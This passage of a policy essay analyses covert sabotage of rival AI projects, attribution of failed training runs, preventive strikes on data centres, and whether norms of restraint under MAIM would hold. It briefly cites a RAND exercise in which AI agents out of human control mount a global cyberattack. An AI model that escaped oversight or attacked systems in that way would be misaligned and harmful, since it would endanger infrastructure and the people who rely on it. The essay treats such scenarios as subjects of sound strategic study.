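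A tolerant norm can also change what a piece of evidence means. Suppose a warning sign, such as an unexplained login before the failure, follows 80 per cent of sabotaged runs and 5 per cent of ordinary failures. The share of failures that are sabotage then makes a large difference:

| Share of 1,000 failures that are sabotage | Signs after sabotage | Signs after ordinary failures | Chance that a sign means sabotage |
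|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | About 50 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Suppose sabotage accounts for 1 per cent of failures under a prohibition and 10 per cent under a tolerant norm. A government that retaliates when sabotage is more likely than not would ignore a sign of sabotage under the prohibition, because the failure would probably have another cause. Under the tolerant norm, it would retaliate after all 125 failures that showed the sign, although 45 of them did not involve sabotage.

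Those mistakes could escalate, because the wrongly accused state would have suffered a real attack and might retaliate. That would make sabotage even more common and every later sign of it more suspicious. Even when sabotage did occur, the victim would have to identify the saboteur. If there were a 64 per cent chance of sabotage and a 70 per cent chance that any saboteur was Chinese, the chance that China had sabotaged the run would be about 45 per cent.

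A tolerant norm could also make governments less eager to retaliate. If Washington wanted to be 75 per cent sure before responding, it would ignore the sign under both norms. The danger therefore depends on whether tolerance raises governments' suspicion more than it raises the certainty they require before retaliating. Silent toleration is the riskier practice here, because governments that hide incidents have little idea how common sabotage is and may assume it is very common.

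The percentages in this example are too high for ordinary failures. Meta's 100,000-chip run failed about eighty times a day, so if sabotage caused 1 per cent of failures, it would happen nearly every day. The example makes more sense for the few failures that engineers struggle to explain. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Only six of those interruptions came from hardware that silently corrupted data.

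Suppose a saboteur added one failure that looked like silent corruption. An investigator who saw the warning sign and compared the failure with all 419 interruptions would estimate the chance of sabotage at about 4 per cent. Another who compared it only with the six similar faults would estimate 73 per cent. The second comparison seems more apt, but its estimate may be too high, because faults that look like sabotage may also produce the warning sign more often. If the sign followed 20 per cent of them, the estimate would drop to 40 per cent. Two competent investigators with the same logs could therefore give their governments opposite advice.

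More evidence would help them agree. If a second sign is equally reliable and independent of the first, seeing both raises the chance that a failure was sabotage to 72 per cent, even when only 1 per cent of failures are sabotage. To find such evidence, developers would need to keep detailed logs and let government investigators read them.

### Whether restraint would carry over to AI

Past restraint is least reliable as a guide to AI when the stakes are highest. Few of the recorded cyberattacks threatened anything that a government considered vital, but leaders who believe in a decisive strategic advantage might see sabotage as a threat to their country's survival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players advised Washington on how to respond to the development of AGI. Players who thought that the first state to build it would gain a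 lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the usual government procedures that normally help to slow retaliation.

Governments also have less time to benefit from restraint if the race has an end point. Suppose a harsh act of retaliation would gain a government 10 units at once but lose it 1 unit a month in further hostilities until the race ended. It would lose more than it gained if the race had 24 months left, but not if it had six. Cyber rivals have had no such end point, so they have always had to consider how the other side might respond later. But states would still have to live with each other after one of them built AGI, and if both kept their nuclear weapons, harsh retaliation could still have consequences after the race ended. The incentive to retaliate harshly is therefore strongest for leaders who think no one will be able to harm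 the winner.

Private companies complicate retaliation because they own the evidence and suffer most of the damage. A company might hide an attack from its own government to protect its reputation, or publicise one that the government had hoped to overlook. It might also hack back without permission, and the other side could mistake this for an official response. Private firms are attractive targets too. In July 2026, members of two congressional committees played a Taiwan crisis game against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent began by disrupting ports. When the American side protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed, the agent moved on to private logistics software and IT providers. A single game against an agent built by the organisers does not reveal Beijing's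 plans, but Iran had made a similar choice with the banks.

Other states, criminals and even AI systems could be mistaken for the rival. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of another RAND exercise, in which AI agents out of human control carried out a global cyberattack. Players recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Such confusion has already occurred outside exercises, during the week of uncertainty over the Hugging Face break-in.

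So far there is little evidence that AI itself makes officials more aggressive. In 2023 CSIS randomly divided 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience into two groups and had both play through the same simulated crisis between nuclear powers. Only one group knew how extensively the rival used AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no significant difference in strategy during the first stage of the crisis, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. With about 15 players in each group, the games could have missed a small or moderate effect. They also did not include an attack on the rival's AI.

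Speed may be a bigger problem. In the game, Red Kraken chose new targets after each American move, and a real automated attacker could do so much faster than investigators can work. If it attacked once a day and the victim took a week to identify it, it would attack seven more times before the victim knew who was responsible. The victim's government might be tempted to automate its response too. If it relied on a warning sign that is right 64 per cent of the time, more than a third of its automatic responses would be mistakes, and no official could wait for better evidence.

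## Whether interference replaces war or leads to it

War could also begin without prior retaliation, if a government attacked because it feared what a rival would do once the rival's AI was ready. A government that can covertly slow the rival's AI project has less need to bomb it. But a failed attempt may lead the rival to hide the project better and leave the government more frightened, so interference could either replace a preventive attack or make one more likely.

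### Why a state might attack a rival that has done nothing yet

War is so destructive that two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives reasons why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength later.

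Suppose the leader in AI and its follower have a dispute over something worth 100. Today each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, win or lose. Each therefore expects 40 from a war, and both would do better by splitting the prize equally. But the leader's AI, once ready, will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. The leader will then expect 80 from a war and accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the follower at most 20. The follower would rather fight now, while it can expect 40. The leader would promise it 50 to prevent that, but nobody could hold the leader to the promise.

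In this example, the follower fights only if AI raises the leader's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, because it would lose less from a smaller shift than from a war. Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and quarrels over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. States could quarrel over Taiwan's chip plants in the same way, since whoever controlled them would be stronger in later disputes.

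If nuclear weapons raised each side's losses from war to 40, no shift in the chance of winning would make the follower attack, because it would expect only 10 from fighting now and at least 40 from a later settlement. But if the leader's AI could disarm the follower, the leader would later win without losses and the follower would get nothing, so the follower might prefer even a terrible war to waiting. Fearon doubts that AI will make such disarmament possible. Miles Brundage, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might still feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

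Fear of decline has led to war in some cases but not in others. The political scientist Jack Levy describes Dale Copeland's argument that Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 because it expected economic and military decline. Levy contrasts this with Britain's decision not to use force against Germany in 1936. According to Scott Silverstone, British leaders feared that military action would not solve their security problem and would produce an unstable and illegitimate peace. A government considering an attack on a rival's data centres would have the same worry, because the rival would probably rebuild.

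### Projects that rivals can and cannot see

A state usually chooses how strong to become, and it can consider how its rivals are likely to react. In the example, a leader that knows the follower is watching could stop when its AI has raised its chance of winning to 70 per cent. The follower would then get 40 from a settlement, as much as it expects from war, and would have no reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that peace prevails when investments in power are perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid shifts in power.

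When investments are hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Debs and Monteiro find that rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose the follower cannot tell whether the leader has a secret project that would raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 per cent. A later settlement gives the follower 60 if there is no project and 20 if there is one. War now gives it 40 either way, so it attacks as soon as it thinks a secret project is more likely than not. When it thinks the odds are only just above even, nearly half of its attacks would be on a leader that had no such project.

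A norm that led developers to conceal harmless work could therefore cause preventive attacks even if the sabotage never provoked anyone. The risk is greatest if developers hide the scale of their computing, one of the few things rivals can now observe fairly well.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* examines doubt over how much power will shift, which has the opposite effect to the doubt in *Known Unknowns* over whether a project exists. Standard models assume that states foresee such shifts, but real governments have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. When the model includes this uncertainty, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer. The uncertainty is very large for AI. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes fail. A government that takes this seriously has less reason to start a war over a data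 centre.

### Interference as a substitute for war

*Hassling* (Schram, 2021) makes the most direct theoretical case that limited interference can keep the peace. Hassling is the limited use of costly, destructive means to curb a rival's growth in power so that the two sides can keep bargaining. The term is broader than sub-threshold interference because it includes openly bombing a reactor. Schram's model shows that hassling can prevent war when a state's rise would otherwise rule out a peaceful bargain. Scholars and officials had tended to see such operations as steps towards war.

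In the earlier example, suppose the follower can spend 5 on sabotage that holds the leader's eventual chance of winning to 60 per cent instead of 90. The leader will later accept a settlement of 50, which leaves the follower with 50, or 45 after subtracting the 5 spent on sabotage. The follower expects only 40 from war. The leader also expects 40 from war and gets 50 from the settlement. Both governments therefore prefer the sabotage to war, although the leader would prefer no interference.

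Related models suggest other ways low-level conflict could prevent war. According to *Hassling as Money Burning*, skirmishing that would continue even after a larger war makes that war less attractive by reducing what the winner could gain. For example, a state would gain little by seizing an AI industry whose staff would keep sabotaging it under foreign control. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment makes a rising state's cooperation more believable, because a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. If China kept accepting inspections while Washington restrained China's AI industry, Washington would have somewhat more reason to trust China.

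Schram's three historical cases have turned out less well than the theory would suggest. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 ended the project without a war. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after twelve years of operations against it, and Russia, whose operations in Ukraine began in 2014, launched a full invasion in 2022, the year after the article appeared. Iran is a fourth case, in which years of sabotage ended in open bombing in 2025. Some of that sabotage had led Iran to enrich uranium to higher levels.

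These cases do not prove that interference caused the wars. States interfere most with rivals they might otherwise fight, so wars should be common among such pairs even if interference does not cause them. Interference may even have postponed these wars by several years. A delay could be especially valuable in AI if the dangerous period is short, because two years of sabotage might get both countries through it or give them time to negotiate an agreement. However, none of the four targets had nuclear weapons, so a war against any of them looked much less dangerous than a war between the United States and China would.

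### How better sabotage can backfire

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), a companion paper, models a state that can become worse off by getting better at interference. The difference from the other paper is that the rising state chooses how far to rise and does not know exactly how good its rival is at interfering. In the AI race, the rising state would be whichever country was about to gain power from its AI, most likely the leader.

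The leader first chooses t, the amount by which its AI will raise its chance of winning a later war. The follower sees t and can go to war at once, accept the leader's progress, or interfere. Interference of amount h cancels that much of the leader's gain and costs the follower h²/F, where F measures how good the follower is at interfering. The follower's net gain, h − h²/F, is largest when h is F/2, and is then F/4. It therefore prefers interference to war as long as

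t ≤ ω + F/4,

where ω is the combined cost of war to both sides. A follower that is good at sabotage will put up with more progress by the leader before it resorts to war.

The leader has to guess this limit because F depends partly on the follower's secret tools and its willingness to use them. In one of Schram's examples, ω is 0.5 and the follower may be reluctant or willing to interfere. The table gives the largest t that each kind of follower would tolerate without war, before and after an improvement in its methods that everyone can see.

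| Kind of follower | Chance | Limit before the improvement | Limit after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to interfere | 20% | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Willing to interfere | 80% | 0.675 | 0.825 |

Before the follower improves at sabotage, the leader can advance by 0.625 with no risk of war. Advancing by 0.675 would gain it only another 0.05 against a willing saboteur, at a 20 per cent risk of war, so it chooses the smaller advance. After the improvement, the bolder choice gains the leader another 0.175, so it takes the risk, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20 per cent. If the whole dispute is worth 1, the follower's average payoff falls from 0.44 to 0.40 despite its improvement, and the leader is worse off too.

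This effect, which Schram calls emboldening, depends on the improvement being uneven. In the example, F rises from 0.7 to 1.3 for the willing saboteur but only from 0.5 to 0.6 for the reluctant one. If F had risen by 0.4 for both, the leader would have remained cautious and there would have been no war. American developers might face a similarly wide gap between the follower's possible responses if they knew that Beijing had excellent cyber tools but did not know whether it would use them or go straight to missiles.

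Better sabotage can also hurt the follower by making its response predictable. If everyone knows the follower will respond with sabotage, it can no longer bluff that it might go to war, and the leader can press closer to the limit. In Schram's example, the leader's advance grows from 0.625 to 0.70, but there is no war before or after the change. For anyone judging a norm by the chance of war, emboldening is therefore a much greater concern than predictability. Predictability mainly shifts gains from the follower to the leader, though it may also encourage the leader to build more dangerous AI.

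Neither effect is inevitable. Schram notes that a state that could destroy its rivals' projects every time at almost no cost might deter them from starting. Covert sabotage of AI falls well short of that because developers can recover quickly.

Schram's main historical example is Iraq. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days after Iraq obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he worried more about inspectors revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. In a recorded conversation, an adviser told him that since their experience in Somalia, the Americans preferred air strikes to sending troops. Schram infers that American skill at limited strikes encouraged Saddam to take risks that ended in the 2003 invasion.

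The recordings make it plausible that Saddam expected air strikes. Schram acknowledges that it is much harder to show he would have been more open if the United States had been worse at them. Saddam also could not have foreseen in 1998 that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would change what Washington would tolerate. And because the American strikes on Iraq were open, they taught him more about likely responses than a hidden attack would have. In *Hassling*, Schram uses the same American operations as an example of how limited force can prevent war. Both accounts may be right about different years, since the operations could have made an invasion unnecessary for a decade while encouraging the behaviour that later provoked one.

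### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what became known as the stability–instability paradox. If two nuclear powers are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight at lower levels with less fear of the consequences. The Cold War offers many examples, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and American support for the rebels who resisted it.

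The paradox implies that secure nuclear forces would make sabotage of AI more common, because neither Washington nor Beijing would expect a ruined training run to end in a nuclear exchange. It also implies that much of this sabotage would stay limited. But Snyder saw that one could argue the reverse, because a small conflict can escalate gradually when nuclear forces are stable, and fear of this might deter the small conflict as well. In a passage that Schram quotes, Snyder judged that the destabilising effect was probably dominant, but that this conclusion needed heavy qualification.

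The case for MAIM depends on both effects to some degree. Sabotage must be safe enough that a state can credibly threaten it, but frightening enough that the other side holds back. These requirements conflict, because a norm that convinced everyone sabotage would never lead to war would weaken the fear that deterrence partly depends on.

AI also differs from the Cold War disputes because it might undermine the nuclear stability that Snyder's argument assumes. Neither superpower thought that winning in Afghanistan would let it escape nuclear retaliation. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would let a state do so, they could no longer treat sabotage as a low-level contest between states whose nuclear deterrents are secure.

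### An illustrative rule for striking

A simple rule shows how interference could push a government either way. Let q be the chance that a military strike on the rival's project works and p the chance that the rival's AI will prove decisive if nobody stops it. Let L be the loss if it does, and C the cost of the war that would follow a strike. The government strikes if

q × p × L > C.

Suppose q is 0.6, L is 100 and C is 25. If p is 0.5, the strike is worth 30, which is more than C, so the government attacks. Sabotage that cuts p to 0.35 lowers the value to 21, so the government does not attack. A failed attempt that raises p to 0.6, perhaps because the rival speeds up its project, increases the value to 36. With these numbers, the government attacks whenever p is above about 0.42.

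The failed attempt did not cause a war in that case, because the government was going to strike anyway. A failed attempt causes a war only when p starts below the line. If p is 0.4, the strike is worth 24 and the government waits, but a failed attempt that raises p to 0.5 makes it attack. Interference therefore prevents wars when governments are already close to attacking, and can cause them when governments are worried but still willing to wait.

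Suppose that in 10 of 100 possible confrontations a government is ready to strike, in 20 it is almost ready, and in the other 70 it is nowhere near. Suppose also that interference prevents five of the 10 strikes. If failed attempts at interference provoke strikes in 20% of the 20 borderline cases, they cause four strikes, and there is one fewer overall. If they provoke strikes in 30% of those cases, they cause six, and there is one more overall. The sign of Δw, the norm's effect on the probability of war, could depend on a difference as small as the one between 20% and 30%.

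A government may also want to try sabotage before it decides whether to go to war. With p at 0.5, its expected loss is 50 if it does nothing. If it strikes immediately, it loses 25 to the war and still has a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 45. If it first tries sabotage, with an even chance of success, and strikes only if that fails, its expected loss is 35 after a success and 49 after a failure, for an average of 42. Sabotage is then the best first move, with a 50 per cent chance that no strike follows.

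The order can reverse if a failed attempt warns the target. Suppose the developer responds by moving its cluster underground, so that q falls to 0.3. A strike would then be worth only 18, so the government would hold back and face an expected loss of 60. Trying sabotage first would therefore have an expected loss of 47.5, which is worse than striking at once. Unless the sabotage had at least a 60 per cent chance of working, a government reasoning this way would skip it and strike while missiles could still reach the cluster.

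The rule simplifies the decision by treating it as an isolated choice by one government, and nobody can estimate p with any confidence. It still helps identify where people disagree. James Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI implies a large C. It also implies a smaller L, because even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If the war would be as bad as losing the race (C = L), no values of q and p can justify a strike.

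### Fear of being struck first

A confrontation can become dangerous even if neither government wants a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

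The fear is stronger when a state gains more by going first. Suppose a state would lose 60 units if it were struck first. If it would lose only 20 by striking first, it attacks once it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one in three. If it would lose 50 by striking first, it attacks only once it thinks that chance is above about 83 per cent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's point that a large advantage from striking first is equivalent to a sudden shift in power, because a state that waits gives the advantage to its opponent.

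Striking first gains a country less against data centres than against missile silos. A strike on silos destroys weapons that could have hit back, whereas a country that loses a data centre still has its missiles. A crisis over AI should therefore be somewhat more stable than a nuclear crisis between countries whose forces are vulnerable to a first strike. This difference would shrink if a country came to rely on the data centre's AI to run its air defences or find enemy submarines.

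Covert access creates its own pressure to act first. An intruder may lose access to a network as soon as the owner discovers it, so a government that fears discovery during a crisis has a reason to use its access immediately. The owner may also see the intrusion as preparation for an attack. If Washington found Chinese code in the cooling systems of several data centres on the same day, it might conclude that a missile attack would follow, even if Beijing had planted the code years earlier as a precaution.

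### The hair-trigger objection

Soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that it could put the balance between the powers on a hair trigger. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's AI is finished, while the evidence is still ambiguous, because afterwards it may be too late.

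Suppose a rival's intelligence recursion would take twelve months to produce a decisive advantage. If a state needs three months to notice it, three more to confirm it, and two to sabotage it, four months remain for diplomacy or a second attempt. If the recursion takes six months, confirming it would use up all the time available. The state would then have to attack on suspicion or go straight to faster and more violent methods.

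MAIM's proponents see it as a way to reduce such dangers. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out their case, calls it a framework designed to prevent escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja's replies to other critics also apply here, since both expect rivals to have time to react and think the danger exists with or without MAIM.

This answers part of the objection. MAIM did not create the fear of a rival's breakthrough, and an agreed way of responding with malware might be safer than an improvised attack. But the pressure to act early grows as AI research speeds up, and the case for MAIM itself relies on research becoming very fast. The reply is convincing if the recursion lasts years but much weaker if it lasts a few months.

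*Against racing to AGI* raises the related difficulty that MAIM works only if governments believe in it. A leader who does not think AI can be decisive will not expect anyone to attack over it, and may push ahead without realising that a rival considers this intolerable. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also keep changing what a dangerous project looks like. A threat aimed at very large data centres would lose its force once developers could train an equally powerful model on many small ones.

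### When hardening leaves only missiles

The same paper warns about projects that only missiles could stop. One reason it gives is that a frontier developer could set large numbers of AI systems to finding and fixing bugs that saboteurs could exploit. The danger arises even if only one important rival loses the ability to sabotage, or if all rivals can still cause damage but too little to matter. A government in that position might also fire at the wrong building if its rival had begun to hide its most advanced work.

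RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a more favourable conclusion about protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose that the United States deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient, an idea they take from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can ride out an attack gives its rival little reason to attack, and has less reason to panic itself.

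Much of the disagreement comes from treating protection against hacking and protection against missiles as the same thing. In the strike rule, a developer that keeps out hackers but stays in one large building leaves q at 0.6. The rival can no longer sabotage the project but, if p is 0.5, still has good reason to bomb it. If the developer spreads its work over many sites, so that q falls to 0.4, a strike is worth only 20 and the rival holds back. Resilience therefore makes peace more likely if it reduces the effect of missiles at least as fast as it reduces the effect of malware. The transition is difficult because the rival can see that its chance to strike is disappearing.

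Karl Mueller's earlier chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes two ways besides protection to avert an attack on AI projects. A state can threaten retaliation, which works poorly against deniable attacks, or reassure its rival, for instance by being open about a project or sharing technology. Reassurance lowers the rival's estimate of p without changing the project. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes basing policy on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

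Formal models at RAND also give some support for looking beyond threats. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the race less stable, but that the players can cooperate under some conditions once they also count the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model gives a similar result.

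### Which state would be likelier to attack

Most of the argument so far concerns a follower that attacks to prevent the leader from gaining a monopoly on AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider a leader that attacks to preserve its monopoly. They develop a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

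That ordering makes sense because a follower has to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may expect to win. A LawAI commentary describes how a country with AGI might be tempted to launch a war of conquest before its rivals could build their own. It also notes that rivals with large nuclear arsenals could threaten to destroy the attacker in return. Even a leader that feared nuclear retaliation too much to attempt conquest might be tempted by a more limited attack on the follower's data centres.

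If Burdette and Demelash are right, it matters whose project the saboteurs delay. With an American lead of seven months, a two-month delay to the American project would shorten any monopoly to about five months and leave less time to exploit it. Delaying China by two months would lengthen the monopoly to nine. Washington might then feel less urgency, because its rival was further behind, or it might have longer to prepare an attack. A delay could therefore have opposite effects on the risk of war and on safety work, because delaying the leader leaves it less time for testing but shortens its monopoly, and delaying the follower does the reverse.

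A monopolist could also use covert interference instead of war. A country with AGI could probably sabotage its rival far more effectively than either side can now, and might keep that rival behind for years without firing a missile. This would be the least violent way to preserve a monopoly, but the rival would have good reason to see it as a slow attempt at conquest.

### The dispute over striking data centres

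In 2026 the idea of bombing data centres moved from theory into American policy debate, mainly through Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS. The report's recommendations include the exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project, setting up diplomatic channels with China, tracking the inputs to AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, but none of these calls for bombing.

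Press coverage was more dramatic. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summarises the idea as simply bombing Chinese data centres and writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable. The report supposes that AGI is near or already exists to examine the consequences, and does not judge whether it will arrive.

The body of the report does, however, discuss what a state that had fallen behind might do, including infiltration, cyberattack and military strikes, some of them before the rival had finished building AGI. Wilkins quotes the observation that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also raises the need to choose targets and weapons and to weigh the risk of a wider conflict. Listing an option for an exercise is very different from advising a president to use it, but officials in Beijing may not make that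 distinction. A published American discussion of preventive strikes gives them a reason to harden or hide their clusters.

Stokes suggests that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Past cyber conflict supports this for ordinary incidents, but it includes no attack on a project that a great power considered vital to its survival. In his scenario, the United States trails China after a surprise breakthrough. The United States currently leads, so China's government would have the stronger motive for such a strike.

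Theft of the technology deserves more attention than it received. A laggard that could steal a copy of the leader's model would lose much less by coming second, so L in the strike rule would be smaller. If theft reduced L from 100 to 40, a strike with a 60 per cent chance of success against an AI that was certain to be decisive would be worth 24, just below the assumed cost of war. Theft could therefore make an attack less likely, although it would also put dangerous models in more hands.

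Recent wars have shown that data centres are military targets. In March 2026, while it was fighting the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The attacks show that an ordinary commercial data centre is hard to defend, and that a state may hit an American company's buildings in a third country when it wants to hurt the United States. In the strike rule, this suggests that q can be high for exposed sites. The attacks are weak evidence about C, because Iran and the United States were already fighting and the additional cost of hitting another building was small.

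They also provide little evidence about p, because Iran attacked cloud facilities as part of a wider war and there was no sign that it hoped to stop a bid for superintelligence. The closest precedents for that motive are the attacks on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, and neither country could threaten a nuclear response. No state has bombed a nuclear power's most advanced technology project in peacetime to prevent it from succeeding.

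## Choosing between prohibition, silence and declared limits

A norm makes the race safer only if governments keep to it even when they would gain by breaking it. Such restraint is hard to secure when sabotage is secret. In the simplest of Root's models, the United States and China play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If they play once, both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

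Root then makes the game more realistic, and most of the additions worsen the outcome. Competition becomes fiercer when an AGI breakthrough might produce "wonder weapons" and when the two countries interact repeatedly. The second result is surprising because game theorists usually expect repetition to help. Only risks that both countries share, such as misalignment, can restore cooperation.

### When a prohibition would hold

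The standard theory of repeated games gives the conditions under which repetition discourages sabotage. Suppose that in each round, each country gets R = 3 if both refrain from sabotage and P = 1 if both commit it, while a country that sabotages a rival who refrains gets T = 5. A country then gains from sabotage in any single round.

The countries agree to refrain until one catches the other cheating, after which both sabotage each other for good. Let q be the chance that a victim detects an act of sabotage and identifies the culprit. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one, so that at 0.9 a gain next round counts for nine tenths of a gain today. Cheating once brings an extra T − R now. If the rival finds out, the cheat loses R − P in every later round, a stream of losses worth δ × (R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Refraining is therefore worthwhile if

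q × δ × (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / [T − R + q × (R − P)].

A weight of 0.5 on the future is enough if victims always catch the culprit, but it has to be 0.83 if they catch only one in five.

The chance that the race will end lowers δ, because a government cannot lose future cooperation if there is no future round. Suppose two governments decide every six months whether to interfere, and discount each round by 5 per cent. If the race never ended, they could sustain a prohibition by catching about one act in twenty. If each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, because somebody built AGI, δ would fall to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and they would have to catch nearly one in three.

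Abraham and colleagues find something similar when the two countries in their model repeatedly choose whether to accelerate and AGI may arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It would be harder to sustain if both countries knew when AGI would arrive. Neither could be punished later for cheating in the last round, so both would cheat in it. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. A government that persuaded its rival that AGI would arrive in a particular month would give it a reason to cheat now.

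On the other hand, covert sabotage causes only small delays, which makes a prohibition easier to keep. If a ruined training run sets the victim back only a few weeks, T might be 3.5 instead of 5, and a weight of 0.56 would be enough even at a detection rate of one in five. During an intelligence recursion, when a month matters much more, T might be 9 and the weight would have to be 0.94. A prohibition is therefore most likely to fail once a recursion is under way.

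False alarms are a bigger problem for AI than for most technologies, because training runs often fail. Suppose an innocent failure looks like sabotage in 5 per cent of rounds, while the chance of an alarm when someone is cheating stays at 20 per cent. The required weight rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Even if nobody cheated, a false alarm would end the agreement after 20 rounds on average. Governments could avoid this by making penalties temporary, such as by suspending talks for six months, but cheats would then have less to fear and detection would have to improve.

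A shared danger can make punishment unnecessary. Suppose both governments believed that any act of sabotage created a risk of disaster that lowered each side's payoff by 3, perhaps because the victim would cut its safety work. A lone saboteur would then get 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither would want to cheat first. Each would still respond to sabotage with sabotage, so they would need some confidence in each other. They would also have to agree about the danger, because a government that thought sabotage made everyone safer by slowing AI down would subtract nothing from its payoff.

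### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a prohibition is the September 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its own companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline.

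The pledge did not cover spying for national security. That summer Washington had disclosed the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people, which officials blamed on China, but stealing government files to identify spies would not have broken the pledge. Whether a theft broke it depended on the hacker's motive, which is usually hard to prove. A commercial motive can be easier to prove, because a stolen design may turn up in a competitor's product.

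In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye counted break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. The number it detected fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But most of the decline came before the pledge, starting in mid-2014. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before the summit officials had signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Some hackers may also have become more selective and harder to detect, in which case the true fall was smaller.

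The agreement did not last. In late 2018 American officials accused China of breaking it, and prosecutors charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies on behalf of Chinese intelligence. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the enforcement condition suggests that worse relations make an agreement harder to sustain. If bad relations reduce R from 3 to 2, the required weight on the future rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even when victims detect every violation, because a violator has less cooperation to lose.

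The pledge is modest evidence that a narrow prohibition can restrain a rival for a year or two when the threat of punishment is believable, which could be long enough to matter in AI. But sabotage is harder to police than commercial theft, because ruining a rival's training run doesn't give the culprit a product to sell that could serve as evidence.

### Whether silence could hold

Silent toleration is easier to enforce in that it has to rule out only acts that governments would treat as war, such as bombing a data centre. Victims would almost certainly notice such acts, so governments can have reason to hold back even if they put much less weight on the future.

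War games also suggest that mutual sabotage can become routine. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, describes what tends to happen in two tabletop exercises about advanced AI. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. The essay's author had not yet come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether. The sample is small, and players do not have to live with their mistakes. But if real governments behaved the same way, silent toleration could last for some time without preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

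Silence is a poor way to set limits on how harmful a hidden act may be. A state that corrupts a dataset and hears no complaint may infer that the victim accepts such attacks, and may then try something worse. Successive leaders would also inherit an unwritten understanding, and a new president who learned about years of sabotage might not feel bound to keep quiet about it.

### Red lines for declared limits

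Declared limits rely on a threat against particular projects, so they need a red line that both sides understand. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, drawing partly on earlier work by Michael Mazarr of RAND, and finds that MAIM has trouble with most of them:

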